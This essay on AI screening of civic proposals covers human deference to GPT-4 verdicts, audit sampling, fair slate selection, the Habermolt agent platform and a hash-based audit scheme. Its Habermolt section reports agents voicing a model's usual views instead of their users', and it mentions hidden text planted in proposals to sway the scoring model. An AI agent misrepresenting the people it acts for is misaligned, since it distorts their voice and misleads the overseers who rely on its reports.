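Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real applications. MIT Solve, which funds social projects through annual contests, had received them for a 2024 contest on global health. The screeners decided whether each application met a minimum standard. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI advice, GPT-4's verdict alone, or its verdict with written reasons. The table shows how often they agreed with GPT-4:

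| GPT-4's verdict | Screeners saw no advice | Saw the verdict | Saw the verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail, on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The last row matters most for a filter. Of every ten applications that GPT-4 marked as failing on a matter of judgment, screeners working alone would have passed between seven and eight. Screeners who saw GPT-4's verdict and reasons passed between four and five. Experts deferred to GPT-4 about as much as other screeners did.

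GPT-4 may have been right when screeners agreed with it, so Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with ratings from outside judges. People who saw only GPT-4's verdict chose better applications than people who worked alone or people who also saw its reasons. The written reasons made people defer more without improving their choices. An operator could therefore hide the model's reasons until the reviewer has made a decision.

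People also follow advice that is plainly unfair. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job applicants with the help of a simulated AI that favoured some racial groups. Each person saw two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one applicant who lacked the right qualifications. Even when the AI was severely biased, people followed its suggestions about 90% of the time, according to HR Dive. Bias fell by 13% among people who first took a test of their unconscious associations. Four of the five applicants were presumably good enough for the job, so people had little reason to resist the advice. A reviewer of city proposals would often be in the same position.

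Careful review also uses up the time that the model was supposed to save. *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* estimates that screening MIT Solve's 2,900 applications by hand in 2025 would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. An AI tool halved that time. It passed or failed the applications it classed as clear and sent the uncertain ones to staff. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, staff rejected between 59% and 73% of these, depending on the category. This focuses staff time on the uncertain cases, but nobody routinely checks the rest, so the tool's mistakes there can go unnoticed.

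### Auditing the rejected proposals

A random sample of the rejected proposals can reveal some of these confident mistakes. Suppose that auditors read 60 of the city's 180 rejections and agree with all of them. If a share p of all rejections were mistakes, the chance of finding none in 60 would be about (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 5%, which would be nine of the 180.

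That calculation treats the pool as endless, but the auditors have already read a third of it. If there were seven mistakes, the chance that all seven were among the 120 unread proposals would be

120/180 × 119/179 × … × 114/174 ≈ 5.5%.

With eight mistakes, the probability would be 3.6%, so after the correction the audit rules out eight mistakes at the 95% level. It doesn't rule out seven, and seven good proposals would fill more than a third of the ballot.

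The next table shows what the city learns from audits of different sizes if they find no mistakes. It uses MIT Solve's rate of four minutes per application:

| Rejections read, out of 180 | Mistakes still possible | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 2 hours |
| 60 | 7 | 4 hours |
| 90 | 4 | 6 hours |
| 120 | 2 | 8 hours |
| 180 | 0 | 12 hours |

With only 180 rejections, the city should probably read them all. Even at half an hour each, that would take 90 hours, which may be acceptable for a vote on millions of pounds. Sampling makes more sense when there are thousands of rejections, but it can then miss many more mistakes. If the city checks 60 out of 18,000 rejections and finds no mistakes, nearly 900 of the rest could still be wrong.

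These figures assume that auditors recognise every mistake they read. If they notice only half, the upper bound for a large pool doubles to about 10%. Auditors who know they are reading rejections are likely to defer to the model and miss mistakes, so the city can mix in some accepted proposals and hide the model's verdicts.

MIT Solve audited 80 applications that its tool had passed or failed without human help. People agreed with 70 of the decisions. In eight cases the tool passed an application that people would have failed, which MIT Solve considers the safer kind of error. In the other two, it failed an application that people passed. On a second look, one of these rejections was right and the other was wrong. MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 decisions were rejections, so the error rate for rejections is unknown. It would be 5% if there were 20 rejections and under 2% if there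 were 60.

A random sample can easily miss mistakes concentrated in one small group. Suppose nine of the 180 rejected proposals were in Polish, and the model misunderstood three of them. Those three are only 1.7% of all the rejected proposals, but a third of the Polish ones. A random sample of 60 has a 29% chance of containing none of the three. If it contains only one, the auditors may dismiss it as a single slip. They can avoid this by reading all nine Polish proposals as well as the random sample. The city can do this for groups it can identify, for example by language or district, but it may not know which proposals came from disabled people or tenants.

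If the city finds one mistake in a sample of 60, it can expect about two more among the 120 unread proposals. It should then read those too, much as CRANE agreed to reassess every application.

### Slates that have to represent everyone

Even if every rejection is defensible, all 20 places could go to proposals that the same half of the city likes. To prevent this, the city needs a rule for the agenda as a whole. Researchers have developed such rules for slates, which are short lists of statements meant to represent a group's opinions.

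Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, let a language model write the statements, but limit it to answering two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- A generative query names a group of people and a number r. It asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating in that group is as high as possible. If r is 4, the model has to please at least four people as much as it can.

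They then prove that the process is fair if the answers are perfect, and test separately how good a real model's answers are.

Their standard of fairness is balanced justified representation. With n people and k places, each place stands for n/k people. It must be possible to match every person to one statement on the slate, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group has a justified complaint. A group has one if all of these are true:

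- The group has at least n/k members.
- There is a statement, on the slate or not, that every member would rate at some level θ or higher.
- Every member rates the statement matched to them below θ.

Suppose that 12 residents have to choose three statements about Cedar Road, so each place stands for four people:

| Statement | Residents who like it |
|---|---|
| A. Close the road so children can walk to school | 1 to 8 |
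| B. Close the road and plant trees | 1 to 7 |
| C. Close the road and add a cycle lane | 1 to 6 |
| D. Keep the road open for the shops | 9 to 12 |

The three most popular statements are A, B and C. But residents 9 to 12, a third of the group, dislike all three and all like D, so they have a justified complaint. If the city chooses A, B and D instead, it can match residents 1, 2, 3 and 8 to A, residents 4 to 7 to B, and residents 9 to 12 to D. Everyone then has a statement they like.

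The process builds such a slate one statement at a time. It asks the model for the statement that would most please four of the remaining people, adds it to the slate, sets aside the four who like it best, and repeats.

To see why this works, suppose a group of four had a justified complaint because they all rate D at θ or higher. Just before the process set aside the first of them, all four were still available, so D was a statement that four available people rated at θ or higher. The process must therefore have chosen a statement that also had four such ratings, and it set aside the four people who rated that statement highest. The first member was one of those four, so they got a statement they rate at θ or higher, and the complaint fails.

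The proof also shows that the guarantee is limited, because a group needs only one satisfied member to meet it. Suppose resident 12 likes the cycle lane as well as D. The city could then choose A, B and C and match residents 9 to 12 to C. The other three would still have nothing they like on the slate, but they are too few for a complaint. The rule also doesn't protect the only person to mention ambulances, or prevent someone from flooding the process with fake participants, since four invented residents would be entitled to a third of the slate.

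Slate A, B, D also has two statements in favour of closing the road. That suits a slate meant to show how opinion divides, but it wastes a place if voters need three different options. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that a slate can meet the standard and still contain redundant opinions.

A city can't ask a model to invent building projects, so it may prefer a simpler rule that selects from existing submissions. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) proposes such a rule for online comments. The platform can rank comments by any score, such as civility, as long as the top comments also satisfy justified representation, a version of the standard without the balanced matching. In tests on comments about campus protests, the rule made the top comments much more representative without lowering other measures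 of quality.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for groups that need one text instead of a slate. It uses a standard called the proportional veto core. Roughly, a group with 30% of the people can rule out the 30% of possible statements it likes least, and the core consists of the statements that no group can rule out. The method questions a sample of people about a sample of statements and, with high probability, finds a statement in or near the core. It has been tested on synthetic preferences.

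### What remains of the guarantee when the model is wrong

Fish and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o answers discriminative queries, which involve predicting how a person would rate a statement. They used a survey about abortion in which 100 Americans each rated five statements from 0 to 6. The model received a person's written answers and four of their ratings, then predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

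GPT-4o was worse at generative queries. It could write a good statement for people who agreed, but struggled to identify which people might agree, so the researchers used clustering software for that step.

In a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. They measure four kinds of error:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
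- δ is how many levels lower people may rate a new statement than the query required.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that the new statement actually wins.
- μ is below 1 if the model writes shorter statements than it is allowed to, and so misses some of the best ones.

A group then has a justified complaint only if it is 1/(γμ) times as large and each member's rating of their own statement falls more than 2β + δ levels short.

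Suppose predictions are off by at most one level, and new statements fall short by up to one level and get 80% of the possible supporters. In the example with 12 residents, a group then needs 4/0.8 = 5 members instead of 4. On a scale from 1 to 7, five people who would all give some statement a 7 could each end up with a statement they rate 4. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other method could guarantee a smaller shortfall in ratings when answers are this inaccurate.

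The 0.93-point error in the earlier test is an average, whereas β is the largest error. If the model is ever wrong by three levels, the allowed shortfall is at least six, the largest possible gap on a seven-level scale, so any slate would meet the guarantee. In simulations, slates were much more representative than this worst case. But the simulated errors were mostly random, while a real model may consistently make its largest errors about the same kinds of people, as the models in the Brazilian study did with conservatives.

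Boehmer and colleagues also built PROSE, a working version that uses GPT-4o and needs only people's existing comments and a word limit. They tried it on suggestions from 41 people in the Bowling Green consultation and on three sets of drug reviews. They checked each slate against many alternative statements, looking for groups with a justified complaint. For Bowling Green, 5% of the alternatives revealed such a group, compared with 13% when GPT-4o wrote the whole slate from a single prompt. For the drug reviews, the figures were 10 to 19% for PROSE and 36 to 65% for the single prompt. GPT-4o also estimated the ratings used in this check, so the check can't detect opinions that GPT-4o misreads.

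PROSE takes little effort from participants, unlike the original method, in which everyone has to answer several open questions, rate example statements and explain the ratings. The original method also doesn't scale easily to a long ballot. If there are too many people to fit in one prompt, Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample can be enough, provided that opinions have some structure. The required sample doesn't grow with the population, but it grows with the fourth power of the number of places. For 20 places, the proof requires a sample at least 256 times as large as for five.

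### Habermolt: agents that rank statements in the open

In the Habermas Machine, one central model writes the statements and another predicts how people would rank them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that gives both jobs to the participants' own agents. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins discussions for them, often while they are away. It writes an opinion, can propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method then picks the winner. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions, statements and rankings, and the site recalculates the result after each change. By late May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

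An explicit voting rule lets anyone with the rankings recalculate the winner, but it can't correct rankings that misrepresent people. When agents wrote opinions from their notes alone, the opinions in a discussion were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions were written after interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents often filled gaps in their notes with a model's usual views.

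Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the same opinions from ten discussions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the statements. Two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged how well each statement represented each participant, compared with one that a single prompt produced. They also rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it. These are five of the ten methods, with GPT-5.4-mini's judgment first:

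| Method | Represents people better than the baseline | How actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single prompt that asks for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley-Terry model | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Central model writes, agents rank | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

Habermolt's own method ranked first for representation with both judges. The choice of voting rule made little difference, while letting agents write the statements seems to have helped a lot. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representation and specificity, because a statement that represents everyone tends to be vague. The evidence for this trade-off is limited because the users themselves weren't asked and the judges disagreed sharply about the most specific statements,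 which beat the baseline 26% of the time with one judge and 87% with the other.

Running agents also costs more than using a single prompt. The method doesn't solve the Cedar Road problem, in which a popular statement leaves open whether cars can use the road.

### Petitions, appeals and lotteries

Ordinary procedures can also give a rejected proposal a second chance, without any new theory. The costs below are rough estimates for the city with 180 rejections:

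| Measure | Cost | Failure it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Petition to reach the ballot | Checking signatures, and a place for each success | Good proposals with no organised supporters |
| Appeal to a person | 18 hours, if one submitter in five appeals and each case takes half an hour | Submitters who never appeal |
| Lottery for the last places | Almost no staff time, but some higher-scoring proposals lose | Good proposals with very low scores |

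If enough residents sign a petition, the proposal goes on the ballot even if the model rejected it, much like a discharge petition in the US House of Representatives. In a vote the size of Boston's, which had 4,919 voters, a 2% threshold would be about 98 signatures. Residents can sign only if they know about the proposal, so the city has to publish its rejections. It also has to check that the signatures belong to real people.

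Zaghouani suggests that a petition signed by 20% of active participants should force the group to reconsider a text. In the paper's example, 12 of 200 participants care about disabled access. They could not reach the threshold of 40 alone, so they would have to rely on individual challenges instead. Each participant could make up to three challenges per round, and members of under-represented groups slightly more. The target for a reply would be four hours.

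A resident doesn't need supporters to appeal, but does need an accurate reason for the rejection to argue against. In 53% of the cases where MIT Solve's tool and its staff both failed an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. They considered 63% of its longer written explanations good enough to send to applicants, though MIT Solve hasn't started sending them. A resident who gets a wrong reason may waste the appeal on it, or give up on a proposal that only needed a small change. The person who hears the appeal should read the proposal before seeing the model's verdict, or they may just repeat that verdict.

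Feedback is a weaker alternative because it helps only with the next attempt. MIT Solve's *Rejection Reconsidered* explains that unsuccessful applicants learn how they compared with those who advanced, and can reuse their answers in a later contest. But applicants get this comparison only from the review rounds onwards, after the stage that uses the AI tool.

A lottery can decide between proposals whose scores are too close to separate. Instead of taking the top 20, the city could take the top 15 and draw the other five from the next 15, giving each of those a one in three chance. Within the draw, a proposal that scored 71.1 would have the same chance as one that scored 71.2. Submitters would also gain less from small tricks to raise their scores. There would still be cut-offs after the 15th and 30th proposals, but crossing one would no longer change a proposal's chance from zero to certainty.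 To decide how many places to draw, the city can run the model several times. If the same 12 proposals make the top 20 every time, they keep their places, and the city can draw the other eight.

The city could also reserve a place on the ballot for a proposal chosen at random from those that are legal and affordable but that the model ranked low. The vote would show whether people support the proposal, which an audit can't show because it only checks whether a rejection followed the rules. With one such place per year, the city would learn slowly, so this works better for an organisation that votes often.

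### Tracing a summary to its sources

None of these measures helps a proposal that reaches the ballot with a bad summary. Noveck, writing for Reboot Democracy, argues that people should be able to trace an AI summary back to what residents said and contest how it represents them.

Zaghouani's design, which nobody has yet tested, tries to trace each part of a summary to the comments that influenced it. Software splits the summary into short clauses and finds the comments most similar to each. Similar wording doesn't prove that a comment influenced the clause, so the software also removes the comment and has the model write the clause again. If the clause changes a lot, the comment probably mattered. The estimated computing cost is $8 for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000. Staff time is a bigger problem, at half an hour for the smaller group and more than 24 hours for the larger one.

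Readers can use links from the summary to the comments to spot an invented or distorted claim, but not an omission, because a missing point has no link. The design therefore also lets residents look up their own comment and see what it influenced. The person who mentioned ambulances on Cedar Road would find that their comment influenced nothing, and could challenge the summary. The software can also warn staff when none of the comments in a group is similar enough to any clause in the summary.

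For a ballot with 20 summaries, it may be enough for the city to link each summary to the full proposal and ask the submitter to approve the wording before the vote. This takes a few minutes per proposal and protects the submitter's meaning. It doesn't protect voters from a summary that makes a proposal sound better than it is, because the submitter has no reason to object.

These checks also work only if people do them. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through Habermolt's own service, only eight had revised one, although the site emails users each week about an action that may misrepresent them. If people who submit proposals corrected summaries at the same rate, about 46 of 50 bad summaries would go uncorrected. Someone who wrote a proposal probably cares more than someone trying out a website, but an operator still shouldn't treat silence as approval. Corrections on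 Habermolt apply only to an agent's future contributions, so users have to find and fix the old ones one by one.

### Proving which model and rules the operator used

An appeal or audit is worth little if the operator can change the scores or the prompt afterwards. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposed a technical solution in April 2026. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different code, and the code doesn't reveal what the file contains. The scheme has five steps:

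1. Before the round opens, the agency publishes hashes of the model, the prompt and the scoring rules.
2. When a proposal arrives, software records a hash of the original file. It then strips out hidden text, records a hash of the cleaned version, and reports anything suspicious.
3. The model scores the cleaned version in a protected area of a computer chip, which even the computer's owner can't read or alter.
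4. The chip signs a record that contains the hashes, the time and the model's full answer.
5. The agency adds the record to a log that would show any later change or deletion.

An independent auditor can then confirm that the agency used the approved model and rules, that it didn't alter the proposal, and that nobody edited the score. This would catch an operator that quietly switched models halfway through a round or raised a favourite's score by hand.

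Bicakci notes that the record doesn't show that a score is fair or correct, because a biased model with bad rules would still produce valid records. People must also trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever keeps the list of approved hashes. If the agency keeps that list, it has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to verify a calculation without revealing it, would avoid relying on the chip, but Bicakci considers them far too slow for large language models. The protected chip also slows the model down, though Bicakci hasn't measured by how much.

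The scheme keeps the scoring rules secret from applicants so that they can't tailor their proposals to the model. This is a serious drawback in a public vote, because residents could hardly object to a weighting they had never seen, even though they would know that the rules stayed the same for everyone. A city could publish the rules and still use the rest of the scheme, but applicants could then tailor their proposals more easily.

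The design also seems to have a gap. Because scores vary between runs, an operator could run the approved evaluation ten times and log only the result it liked best, and every record in the log would still be genuine. To prevent this, the chip would have to number its runs, so that an auditor could see that nine were missing.
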